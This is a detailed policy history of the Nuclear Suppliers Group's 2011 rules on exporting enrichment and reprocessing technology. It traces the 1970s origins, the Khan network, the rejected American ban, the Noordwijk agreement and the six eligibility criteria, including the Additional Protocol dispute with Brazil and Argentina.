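# The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rules on transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology

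## Enrichment, reprocessing and the suppliers' rules before 2011

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of governments that agree by consensus on non-binding conditions for nuclear exports. In June 2011 its 46 members rewrote their rules on the two most sensitive technologies in the civil nuclear trade: enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. The new text lists the conditions a state must meet before a member may sell it either technology. Suppliers should also deliver enrichment plants on terms that let the buyer run them but not copy them.

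The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, publishes the group's rules as circular INFCIRC/254. Part 1, the Guidelines, covers items made for nuclear use. Part 2 covers dual-use items, which also have ordinary industrial uses. The passages the group replaced in 2011 dated from the 1970s and totalled four sentences.

### Why one plant can serve a reactor or a weapon

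About seven of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that splits readily enough to run most reactors or drive a bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. An enrichment plant removes uranium-238 little by little, today mostly by passing uranium in gas form through long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent.

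Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to make bomb material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Removing about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms leaves seven uranium-235 atoms in 175, or 4 per cent, which is reactor fuel. Removing another 167 leaves seven in eight, which is close to weapons grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the process, but the conclusion still holds. An operator who has made reactor fuel can do the remaining enrichment by feeding the product through the same kind of machine again.

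A running reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium. A reprocessing plant chops up the used fuel, dissolves it and separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the waste. The owner can mix the plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel, or use it in a weapon. Viski (2012) points out in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* that a weapon needs only a relatively small amount. The first published Guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), required the strictest protection for any stock of 2 kilograms of plutonium or more.

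*Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (McGoldrick, 2011) adds that reprocessing plants are difficult and expensive for inspectors to monitor, and that secret centrifuge plants are hard to detect. McGoldrick, a former US negotiator of nuclear cooperation agreements, also worries that having an enrichment or reprocessing plant may make a government more receptive to its own advocates of a bomb. He does not have the same worry about power reactors, because he sees little evidence that a nuclear energy programme makes a weapons programme more likely. He also notes that a country with only a few reactors has little economic reason to build its own enrichment or reprocessing plants.

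### The treaty and the inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy, with no exception for enrichment or reprocessing. A party may leave the treaty on three months' notice. McGoldrick and Viski both conclude that a state could buy a plant, accumulate bomb material, withdraw, and build a weapon without technically breaking the treaty.

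Viski cites North Korea, which withdrew in 2003. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union had supplied North Korea with a research reactor, and limits on enrichment and reprocessing sales would not have covered it.

The IAEA uses safeguards, meaning material accounts and inspections, to check that states keep their promises under the treaty. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, which older documents call "full-scope", puts all of a state's nuclear material under inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme that checks on declared sites had missed. In 1997 the agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activities.

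### India's test and the sales of the 1970s

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor for which Canada had supplied the technology and the United States the heavy water. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, notes that CIRUS had no safeguards, in part because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

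The NPT gave exporters only partial guidance. It required safeguards on nuclear exports, and a committee under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger had drawn up a "trigger list" of items that required them. But the list covered equipment and material but not know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty.

Exporters were meanwhile negotiating to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil. In McGoldrick's judgement, none of the five had a commercial reason to buy it, and some faced military threats or wanted at least the option of building a nuclear weapon.

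The largest deal was with Brazil, where West Germany agreed on 27 June 1975 to build eight power reactors over 15 years for around DM 12 billion. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) quotes a description of the deal as the "largest single export in German history". It also included a reprocessing plant, as DW reports, and an enrichment plant using a still experimental method that separates uranium in jets of gas. Brazil's military government wanted both plants because it believed that the United States was an unreliable source of fuel and was stalling Brazil's programme, according to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany*. But Fred Iklé, the US arms control director, told the West German ambassador that such plants made no economic sense in a country like Brazil. The United States itself had more than fifty reactors and no working reprocessing plant, according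 to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

South Korea wanted a pilot reprocessing plant from France. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, warned Kissinger that even the pilot plant could yield enough plutonium for several bombs a year if Seoul abandoned its treaty and safeguards obligations. Lodal and Elliott, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, proposed telling the Koreans that the plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, including a pending loan for their second US-built power reactor. Before selling South Korea any reactors, Canada also wanted assurances that the plant would not go ahead, and The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) dates the resulting agreement to January 1976. France had let Washington know that it would not object if Seoul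 cancelled.

Pakistan had also ordered a French reprocessing plant. According to Stewart's account, which draws on British archives, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the transfer.

Under American pressure, France and West Germany also changed their general policies. In December 1976 the French government announced that it would authorise no more contracts to sell industrial reprocessing plants abroad until further notice. West Germany announced in June 1977 that it would license no exports of reprocessing plants, also until further notice. Neither government mentioned enrichment in its announcement, although German officials later said it was safe to assume that the same policy applied. These national policies went further than anything the exporters had agreed as a group.

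### How the suppliers reached their first rules

Kissinger had authorised secret talks among exporters after the Indian test. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany met in London in April 1975. France was the hardest to bring in, but its participation was essential because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French diplomats feared that countries without nuclear industries would see the group as a "cartel". Kissinger agreed to their requests that the group decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential.

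That bargain shaped the text. Washington first proposed making comprehensive safeguards a condition of sensitive sales. France would not impose on others the obligations of a treaty it had rejected, so the group settled for safeguards on the exported items and on plants derived from them. Washington also wanted to require supplier involvement in any exported enrichment or reprocessing plant, but other governments resisted strongly, and the final text only encouraged it. The group replaced proposed "stringent" conditions for sales to unstable regions with a promise to consult one another on sensitive cases. When French officials predicted that the talks would produce a lowest common denominator, George Vest, the American official in charge of them, replied that this was the nature of the exercise.

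The seven finished their negotiations in November 1975 and then enlarged the group to fifteen. In September 1977 the group decided to publish its Guidelines, partly to counter talk in developing countries of a secret cartel, and the IAEA issued them in February 1978.

### What the old paragraphs 6 and 7 required

The clauses on enrichment and reprocessing were paragraphs 7 and 8 in 1978. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2003) numbers them 6 and 7, and they kept those numbers until they were rewritten in 2011. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* lists nine revisions of Part 1 up to 2007. The wording of these clauses barely changed across those revisions.

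Under paragraph 6, suppliers were to "exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive facilities, technology and material usable in weapons. The paragraph did not define restraint or name any kind of buyer that a supplier should refuse, so a government could consider a sale carefully, go ahead with it and claim to have complied. If a sale did go ahead, suppliers were to "encourage" the buyer to accept supplier or multinational involvement as an alternative to a purely national plant, but they could still supply the plant if the buyer refused. Suppliers were also to promote regional fuel centres under multinational control, though no country had to join one.

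Paragraph 7 was firmer but applied only to enrichment. The buyer had to agree not to design or run the plant, or any later plant based on the same technology, to produce uranium enriched above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. If the supplier consented, the only other provision was that someone should advise the IAEA. The 20 per cent ceiling is generous. In the example of the 1,000 atoms, a plant has removed 965 by the time it reaches 20 per cent, and it needs to remove fewer than 30 more to reach weapons grade.

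Neither paragraph tried to stop the buyer from copying what it had bought. The reference in paragraph 7 to later plants took copying for granted, and the IAEA circular of 1978 had a separate rule for it: for at least 20 years, suppliers would presume that any new plant of the same type in the buyer's country used the transferred technology, and safeguards would have to cover it. A state could reproduce the plant as often as it liked, provided it let the inspectors in. McGoldrick explains that the group dropped this rule in 1992, when it made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply. (India's later exemption from that condition, he adds, reopened the gap in its case.)

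Besides the comprehensive safeguards agreement, other parts of the 2003 Guidelines required promises of peaceful use, physical protection, and the supplier's consent before the buyer passed the technology on. Under paragraph 10, suppliers were to approve a sale only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, but each supplier made that judgment itself. A buyer did not need an Additional Protocol or a clean record with the IAEA, and it did not have to explain why it wanted the plant.

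McGoldrick recounts that in 1995 Russia's atomic energy minister agreed, in a secret protocol, to provide Iran with a centrifuge enrichment plant. Paragraphs 6 and 7 did not flatly forbid this, so much depended on diplomacy. American pressure persuaded Moscow to limit its cooperation to the reactor project at Bushehr, though Russian organisations kept working with Iranian research centres.

### The Khan network

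While France was winding up its contract for a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, Pakistan was already pursuing enrichment, the other route to a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. By Stewart's account, he supplied Pakistan with Urenco's centrifuge designs in 1974 and returned home the next year to run the enrichment programme. He then bought components through Urenco's European supply chain, and Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, the year the IAEA published the Guidelines.

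Most of what Khan bought was dual-use and needed no nuclear export licence. In 1976, British officials noticed that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. Inverters are common in lifts, but some high-frequency models also drive centrifuges. The officials had no working forum in which to raise the matter, so Britain had to approach other manufacturing countries one at a time. The full NSG did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991, because France would not accept comprehensive safeguards and the American government had turned its attention to reprocessing. The group did not agree common controls on dual-use goods until 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq.

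Khan later turned his buying network into a sales operation that supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

None of these buyers had applied to an NSG government for a licence to import an enrichment plant from Khan, and Pakistan was not a member of the group. Paragraphs 6 and 7 set out what a government should consider when a company asked permission to export. They could not stop people from stealing drawings or middlemen from ordering parts under a false description. Viski finds no country that, since the NSG began, has gained enrichment or reprocessing technology by openly importing it from a supplier. She lists the methods states used instead,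 including false end-user certificates, front networks, recruited scientists and secret help from other governments.

There is still an argument for stricter conditions on licensed sales, although this history makes them look like an odd remedy. Khan's designs came from a legitimate commercial enterprise in a country that fully intended to keep them safe, and each further plant gives more people access to the same kind of knowledge. States could also acquire the technology lawfully under Article IV, although none had yet built a bomb that way. In February 2004 the United States asked the group to close that route to newcomers.

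## From a proposed ban to agreed criteria, 2004 to 2011

President George W. Bush proposed the ban in a speech on 11 February 2004, a week after the Khan network became public. He asked NSG members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants. In exchange, exporters would guarantee reactor fuel at a reasonable price to states that renounced both technologies. The United States also wanted the group to make an Additional Protocol a condition for all nuclear exports.

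American officials had first raised the idea of tighter rules in 2001, according to Viski. Russia had shipped 57 tons of fuel to the Tarapur power plant in India under an exception for transfers essential to safety. Other members thought the exception covered only an imminent radiological disaster, but they could not stop the sale. The Americans worried that a supplier might stretch the rules in the same way to sell something more sensitive.

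### Why most members rejected a ban

*New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011) recounts that virtually every other government in the group objected to the ban. Most had no enrichment or reprocessing plants, so the ban would have permanently excluded them from the technology. *U.S. Joins Others Seeking Nuclear Export Criteria* (Boese, 2008) counts 15 countries with such plants, working or idle. Five of them (India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) were outside the NSG, which by then had 45 members. Ten members therefore had plants, some of them small, and 35 had none. The group decides by consensus, so each of those 35 governments could veto the ban.

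American officials made it harder to win support for the proposal. John Bolton, then the under secretary of state for arms control, told an NPT meeting in 2004 that the treaty "provides no right to such sensitive nuclear technologies". A later American programme divided the world into "fuel-cycle states" and "reactor states". According to McGoldrick, governments without enrichment or reprocessing plants saw this as an attempt to make the division permanent. Washington eventually softened its position on fuel guarantees, saying that a state that had no plant at the time could use them without renouncing anything. It continued to insist on the ban on sales until 2008.

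In 2004, France suggested that the group instead agree on conditions that a buyer had to meet. Canada followed some months later with a draft that became the model for the rest of the talks. Arms Control Today's *No Consensus on Nuclear Supply Rules* credits Canada with separating two kinds of condition. A buyer would have to satisfy all the objective criteria, such as not being in violation of its safeguards. A supplier could also apply subjective criteria, such as whether the buyer's nuclear programme made economic sense, but could sell even if the buyer did not meet them.

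When the group met in Oslo in June 2005, the ban was "essentially dead", in the journal's words. The United States still preferred it, but also tried to make sure Iran could never meet the criteria. It proposed to disqualify any country to which several members had refused dual-use goods. A dozen suppliers had by then turned down 45 Iranian requests. Russia wanted this criterion to be subjective, because it did not think other countries' refusals should take away a government's right to decide on its own trade. In the 2011 text, such refusals are a reason for particular restraint.

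Bush's proposed ban would have judged states by whether they already had plants, while the criteria were meant to judge them by their conduct. A government without plants could qualify under Bush's rule only by building them, but it could work towards meeting the criteria by joining the NPT, accepting inspections and tightening its export laws. Bush's rule would also have excluded Canada however good its record, while Iran would have come closer to qualifying with each plant it finished, although other parts of the Guidelines might still have prevented a sale.

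The distinction does not hold for every criterion. A test of regional stability depends on a country's neighbours, so Turkey could not improve its position by behaving well. Joining the NPT is formally a choice, but India could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, so for India the condition works much like a ban. Members also disagreed over criteria that did concern behaviour. Any government can sign an Additional Protocol, but Argentina and Brazil had not signed one and opposed that condition from the outset.

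Governments often objected to rules that might exclude them, but that does not explain every objection. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that South Africa opposed requiring an Additional Protocol even though it had signed one. The Netherlands, which already had enrichment through Urenco, opposed the test of regional stability. Criteria were also more practical than a ban because negotiators could take them one at a time, rewording or dropping one condition to satisfy a government while keeping the rest. Bush's ban would have excluded some 35 members, and no change of wording could have avoided that without giving up the ban.

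### The American change of course

In spring 2008 the Bush administration accepted the criteria-based approach, and the group discussed the American version in Vienna on 21 and 22 April. It kept the main conditions from earlier drafts and added three:

- Suppliers would sell plants only as a "black box", which the buyer could run but not copy.
- Suppliers would take into account whether a sale might lead the buyer's neighbours to seek the same technology, or make the region less stable.
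- Suppliers would sell nothing to countries that had promised to do without the technology. This was aimed at North and South Korea, which had made that promise to each other in 1992.

Canada led the opposition to the black box, the Netherlands and South Africa objected to the regional test, and South Korea objected to the condition about past promises. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Export Criteria Lacks Consensus* (2008) inferred that the annual meeting in Berlin that May ended without agreement, because the closing statement left the criteria out.

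In September 2008 the NSG, at the request of the United States and other suppliers, exempted India from its requirement for comprehensive safeguards. The administration then had a new reason to hurry, because it still needed Congress to approve its nuclear agreement with India. To help win that approval, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice promised the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that she would seek an NSG ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to states outside the NPT. She said this would be the US government's "highest priority" at the group's next meeting, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Make Progress on New Rules* (2008).

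### The clean text of November 2008

Negotiators met in Vienna on 19 and 20 November and produced a draft they called the "clean text" because it had no brackets around disputed wording. Under this draft, members would authorise a sale only if the buyer met the objective criteria, which included NPT membership, a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. They would also consider subjective criteria, such as regional stability and whether the buyer had a credible reason for wanting the technology.

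The draft depended on three concessions. The United States and Canada agreed to apply the black-box condition to existing enrichment technologies and to handle new ones separately. Argentina and Brazil could rely on their regional inspection arrangement instead of an Additional Protocol. To accommodate South Korea, the United States dropped the condition about past promises altogether.

Diplomats hoped to finish within weeks. On 4 December the American embassy in Ottawa told Washington that Canada would join the consensus, according to a cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008). A Brazilian official told American diplomats he hoped to have a positive answer the following week, according to another cable Scoop published. But South Africa's representative, Abdul Minty, had not attended the November session, and diplomats already expected trouble from his government. They seem to have paid less attention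 to Turkey. Viski cites a 14 November cable from the American embassy in Ankara about Turkish concern over the subjective criteria.

### The G8 pledges

While the NSG negotiated, the Group of Eight (G8), made up of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States, adopted interim measures. From 2004, its leaders endorsed a one-year moratorium on new transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology at each annual summit, which Boese describes as a stopgap until the NSG agreed on something more specific. At L'Aquila in Italy in July 2009, they promised instead to apply the clean text as "national policy" for a year. Arms Control Today's *NSG Makes Little Headway at Meeting* adds that they urged the NSG to reach consensus before the end of 2009. The NSG did not, and in 2010 the G8 renewed the pledge for another year.

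The pledges covered most of the governments that could supply enrichment or reprocessing technology. McGoldrick lists the commercial enrichment suppliers as companies based in the United States, Russia, France and the three Urenco countries, and of these countries only the Netherlands was outside the G8. All four countries with large commercial reprocessing plants (Britain, France, Japan and Russia) were members. Nearly every likely seller would therefore have applied the terms of the clean text to a buyer in 2010, even though the NSG had not adopted it. However, each pledge lasted only a year, and none covered China, an NSG member with its own plants.

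### How one member can hold up the rest

The NSG holds a plenary meeting once a year, and a consultative group of officials meets several times in between to prepare decisions. Both work by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. According to a diplomat quoted in *Accord on New Rules Eludes Nuclear Suppliers* (Arms Control Today, 2009), if only one country is holding out, the consultative group may send the issue up to the plenary, where more senior officials might break the deadlock. If several countries object, the diplomat said, sending it up could "ruin it".

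At the Budapest plenary in June 2009, Turkey opposed the subjective criteria and the black-box condition, and South Africa opposed any condition beyond NPT membership. The members agreed only to keep working on the rules.

The next plenary, in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 2010, ended the same way. A month earlier, the NPT's 189 parties had stressed that signing an Additional Protocol was voluntary, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Suppliers in New Zealand* (2010). That gave South Africa a new argument. India, which was outside the NSG and stood to lose from the NPT condition, had reportedly pressed France, Germany and Russia to put off a decision.

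By November 2010 Gary Samore, a senior American official, was talking about ending the negotiations if the next meeting made no progress. He told the Arms Control Association that he did not believe in "wasting effort on things that are not going to be successful". He saw little harm in failure because the old instruction to exercise restraint would stay in force, and he thought everybody read it as "don't sell it".

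If Samore was right, a list of criteria might even make sales easier, since suppliers would know when they could approve one. Piet de Klerk, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group from June 2011, came close to saying so in Arms Control Today's *The NSG in a Time of Change*. He said many suppliers had treated "restraint" as a ban but were uneasy with such a loosely defined term and wanted rules for cases where a country had a legitimate need. Samore's "everybody" is an exaggeration, however, because Russia's atomic energy minister had not read "restraint" as a ban when he agreed to provide Iran with a centrifuge plant in 1995.

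### Agreement at Noordwijk

Turkey withdrew its objections in early 2011, after negotiators deleted the references to regional stability and a credible rationale. The new wording lets suppliers take account of "any relevant factors" at their "national discretion". Hibbs thinks the change made no difference in substance, because a supplier could still refuse a sale for the reasons Turkey had wanted to remove.

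That left South Africa as the only holdout when the plenary opened in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, on 23 June 2011, and it agreed during the meeting. By then the negotiators had moved the Additional Protocol from the list of conditions on the buyer to a separate paragraph addressed to suppliers, with looser wording that accommodated Argentina and Brazil. De Klerk recalled that this was one of the last issues under negotiation. Brazil also agreed to keep discussing whether to require an Additional Protocol for all nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, a requirement the United States had sought since 2004.

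The group had taken seven years to reach consensus, four of them spent on a ban that most members had rejected at the start. Hibbs reports that the governments knew the wording on the Additional Protocol was vague and accepted it to reach agreement on the whole package. Brazil took the wording to mean that it did not need an Additional Protocol, while de Klerk said that the protocol was now the norm and that any exception would be only temporary.

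Because the group decides by consensus, no government could say that a majority had forced the rules on it. Consensus also makes the rules hard to loosen, because any member can block a change. The United States had begun to promote India's membership, and Hibbs argues that India, once inside the group, could block new restrictions but could not remove the NPT condition on its own.

In its public statement of 24 June, the NSG said only that members had agreed to strengthen their guidelines on sensitive technologies. It did not release the new paragraphs, but Arms Control Today, which published *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports*, received a copy, and the IAEA issued the official text in late July.

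## Which states are eligible: the criteria of paragraph 6

The new paragraph 6, as it appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), still opens with the old instruction to exercise restraint. Under paragraph 6(a), suppliers should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the recipient meets six criteria. A supplier may still refuse a country that meets all six, because paragraph 6(b) lets it weigh other factors at its own discretion.

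Each supplier government decides under its national law whether a country qualifies. The group takes no collective decisions on licence applications, according to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Under paragraph 6(d), a supplier should consult the other members about the non-proliferation terms of a sale before deliveries begin, but the paragraph gives them no power to stop the sale. Dozens of governments therefore apply the criteria separately, and they are more likely to reach the same answer where they can all check the same record.

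The conditions apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the NPT, a country is a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition. India has nuclear weapons but first tested one in 1974, so it would count as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

### The six criteria

The buyer must first be a party to the NPT and in "full compliance" with it. The treaty's depositary governments keep a list of parties, so membership is easy to check. Compliance is harder to judge because the treaty created no body to rule on it. The IAEA reports on compliance with the obligation to accept safeguards, but it does not rule on others, such as the obligation not to seek help in making a weapon. Suppliers must judge those for themselves and could reach different conclusions about the same country.

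On safeguards, the second criterion directs suppliers to the IAEA's own reports and decisions. It rules out a country in any of these situations:

- The IAEA's staff have reported that the country is in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the agency's Board of Governors is still considering the report.
- The Board has called on the country to do more to comply, or to build confidence that its nuclear programme is peaceful, and the matter is still open.
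- The staff have reported that the agency currently cannot carry out safeguards there.

The Board consists of 35 governments and may take a long time to act on what inspectors find. A country is ineligible while the Board considers a report that it is in breach, even before any vote. Friendly governments on the Board might be able to delay a vote, but this would only prolong the period in which suppliers should refuse to transfer the technology.

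The country becomes eligible again if either the Board or the UN Security Council decides that there are adequate assurances about its compliance and its peaceful purposes. Since no member has a veto on the Board, a country could regain eligibility through the Board even if a permanent member of the Security Council objected.

This criterion applies only to open cases. A government that once hid an enrichment programme and later satisfied the Board has the same standing as one that never hid anything. The criterion also covers only "serious breaches of proliferation concern", so a supplier need not refuse a country over a late report or a small accounting error. The paragraph does not specify who decides which breaches are serious.

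Under the third criterion, the buyer must adhere to the NSG's Guidelines and must have reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in April 2004, obliges every state to have such controls. A country can adhere to the Guidelines without joining the group, by declaring that it will follow them. The criterion exists because a country that buys enrichment technology may later be able to sell it. A buyer that adheres to the Guidelines agrees to apply paragraph 6 to its own exports.

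The evidence that a buyer has good export controls is thin, though, because it comes from the buyer. The criterion is whether a government has filed a report, and most governments had done so by 2011. A supplier that doubts the report can turn to paragraph 9, under which suppliers should consider restraint where a buyer's weak export controls create a risk of resale (as printed in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea*, 2016).

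The fourth criterion is an agreement between the two governments in which the buyer promises not to use what it receives for any explosive, to accept permanent safeguards on it, and to respect limits on passing it on. Permanent safeguards are meant for the case that worried McGoldrick and Viski, in which a state buys a plant and then leaves the NPT. The state would still be bound by its promise to the supplier even if its comprehensive safeguards agreement lapsed.

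Under paragraph 4 of the Guidelines, if the IAEA can no longer inspect, the supplier and the buyer should work out their own means of verification. If the buyer rejects them, it should let the supplier take the items back. A government that has just expelled inspectors seems very unlikely to hand over an enrichment plant, but its promise would still give the supplier and other governments clear grounds for treating the refusal as a violation.

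The fifth criterion concerns physical protection, meaning the guards, barriers and procedures that protect a plant from theft and sabotage. The buyer must commit to standards that it has agreed with the supplier and that follow current international guidelines. The supplier judges whether the commitment is good enough. For enrichment plants, suppliers should also satisfy themselves under paragraph 7(f) that the buyer's security in practice is at least equal to their own.

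The last criterion, which concerns accidents, requires the buyer to have committed itself to the IAEA's safety standards and to adhere to "accepted international safety conventions". The conventions a country has joined are public knowledge, but paragraph 6 does not list the accepted ones, so the supplier has to decide which ones count.

The fourth and fifth criteria require promises to a particular supplier, so a country can meet them only in relation to that supplier. Brazil might qualify to buy from France while lacking the agreements it would need to buy from Russia. A government that wants a plant badly enough will usually sign the required agreements, and it can easily file a report on its export controls. The requirements on NPT membership and safeguards record are therefore the main obstacles for buyers.

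### Refusals of dual-use goods

The opening sentence of paragraph 6 adds a warning sign from Part 2, the rules on dual-use goods. When a member refuses a licence for such goods, it sends the others a denial notification. The other members should then not approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused it. This stops a buyer from quietly trying one country after another until one agrees to sell.

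Under paragraph 6, suppliers should be especially restrained towards a state if more than one member has an active notification about "entities" on its territory. An entity can be a private company or a laboratory, so a government may come under suspicion because of buyers it does not control. According to Hibbs, a notification stays active for two years, so the provision will eventually stop applying to a country whose companies no longer seek suspicious goods.

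Hibbs also writes that notifications of this kind barred India from enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011. This overstates their effect. The opening sentence of paragraph 6 calls only for restraint, and the paragraph requires refusal only if the recipient fails any of the six criteria in 6(a).

In the IAEA's 2026 circular, the NSG claims that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If this is right, few governments that have joined the NPT will ever face a refusal. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because members notify each other of refusals in confidence.

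### The Additional Protocol "or, pending this"

Under paragraph 6(c), suppliers should also authorise a transfer only if the buyer has in force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this," is carrying out "appropriate" safeguards agreements with the IAEA. These include a regional arrangement for accounting and control, if the IAEA's Board has approved it.

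Hibbs points out that the only two such regional arrangements are Euratom, which covers the European Union, and the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Euratom's members already had Additional Protocols, so in practice the exception served Brazil and Argentina.

The two countries set up ABACC in 1991, after years in which each had developed enrichment without full international inspection. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. In the same year, both countries signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under which the two agencies carry out joint inspections. The agreement puts all nuclear material in both countries under safeguards, so Brazil and Argentina meet the first half of 6(c), and the dispute was about the second half.

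Brazil argued that this system made an Additional Protocol unnecessary. Its other reasons, according to Viski, were that a protocol would cost money and bring new regulations that might hold back the country's nuclear industry. Brazil also thought it unfair to ask more of states without nuclear weapons while the states that had them were not keeping their promises to disarm. Viski lists national pride as a further reason. Hibbs traces the opposition mainly to officials in the Ministry of Defence and to Brazil's defence posture. The Brazilian navy had developed the country's centrifuges and was working on a nuclear-powered submarine.

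Viski and Hibbs explain Argentina's refusal to sign the protocol differently. Viski finds no public explanation and infers that Argentina's reasons resembled Brazil's. Hibbs is more specific, saying that Argentina had no real objection to the protocol and held back out of consideration for Brazil. If he is right, the decision lay largely with Brazil.

Officials at the IAEA and in some NSG governments replied that ABACC and the protocol serve different purposes. ABACC's inspectors check material and plants that the two governments have declared, as the IAEA had done in Iraq before 1991. An Additional Protocol gives the IAEA wider access at short notice and lets it take environmental samples beyond declared locations. Without those powers, the agency cannot say with confidence that a country has no hidden plants. The officials also feared that a permanent exemption for two countries would make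 it harder to persuade others to sign.

Hibbs thinks the critics were right about undeclared activities, though he credits ABACC with going beyond routine IAEA practice at the plants it covers. Close inspection of a purchased enrichment plant would make it hard for the buyer to divert uranium from it. But a buyer that had learned to make centrifuges could install more elsewhere, and inspectors confined to declared sites would have difficulty finding them.

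South Africa had its own protocol, so its objection was one of principle. It argued that the protocol is a voluntary agreement between a state and the IAEA, and that suppliers should not make it an obligation. An American embassy cable from January 2009, quoted by Viski, describes South Africa's wish to protect the NSG from action that others could see "as discriminatory".

When the group made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply in 1992, it asked nothing new of NPT parties, because the treaty already obliged those without nuclear weapons to accept them. The treaty does not oblige anyone to sign an Additional Protocol, so requiring one goes beyond it. But a country that declines to sign loses only the chance to buy enrichment and reprocessing technology from NSG members, and members may set their own conditions for what they sell, as paragraph 4(e) of the Guidelines already stated.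 Several suppliers had begun to require a protocol on their own authority, and a 2003 European Union strategy called for making it a condition of nuclear exports.

#### From the clean text to the final wording

Under the clean text, a regional arrangement could replace an Additional Protocol if it served "the same objective". Critics disliked this wording because it treated ABACC as an equal substitute. The final text no longer claims equivalence. Its phrase "pending this" suggests that a regional arrangement is good enough for now and that a protocol will follow, but the text sets no deadline.

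Hibbs sees the main difference between the two drafts as being that the earlier one obliged buyers to have a protocol, while the later one directs suppliers to require it. The difference is smaller in practice, because paragraph 6(a) is also addressed to suppliers, and a supplier that follows both paragraphs will ask the same buyer for the same documents. Removing the protocol from the list of criteria mattered more to governments that did not want it to be a condition of eligibility.

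Within days, on 28 June 2011, ABACC published a statement whose title said that the NSG had recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an "alternative criterion" to the protocol. Viski, by contrast, thinks Brazil and Argentina could receive a transfer without a protocol but that suppliers would expect them to bring one into force eventually. The word "pending" supports her reading because it implies that a protocol should follow. But ABACC could reply that a temporary arrangement with no end date may continue indefinitely.

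A supplier could get round the disagreement by signing a contract with Brazil that makes delivery depend on a protocol being in force, an option Hibbs mentions. He thought it unlikely, however, that any holder of the technology would sell it to either country for an indefinite period. Both already had their own enrichment programmes, so the argument was more about status and precedent than a planned purchase.

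The 2016 edition of the Guidelines repeats this wording exactly. At the end of 2024, neither Brazil nor Argentina had signed an Additional Protocol, so the "pending this" provision had applied for more than 13 years. This did not prevent Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, Gustavo Zlauvinen, from chairing the NSG in 2025–26.

### India's exemption and what it left out

India could not meet the first criterion or the main condition in 6(c), because it had never joined the NPT and did not open its military plants to inspection. The Indian government nevertheless believed that the NSG had settled the matter in its favour three years earlier.

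In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans to resume civil nuclear trade. The NSG's rules prevented this because paragraph 4 required comprehensive safeguards. At an extraordinary meeting in Vienna on 4–6 September 2008, the group agreed by consensus to make an exception (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *NSG Public Statement*, 2008). Four days later, President Bush submitted the American agreement with India to Congress (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*).

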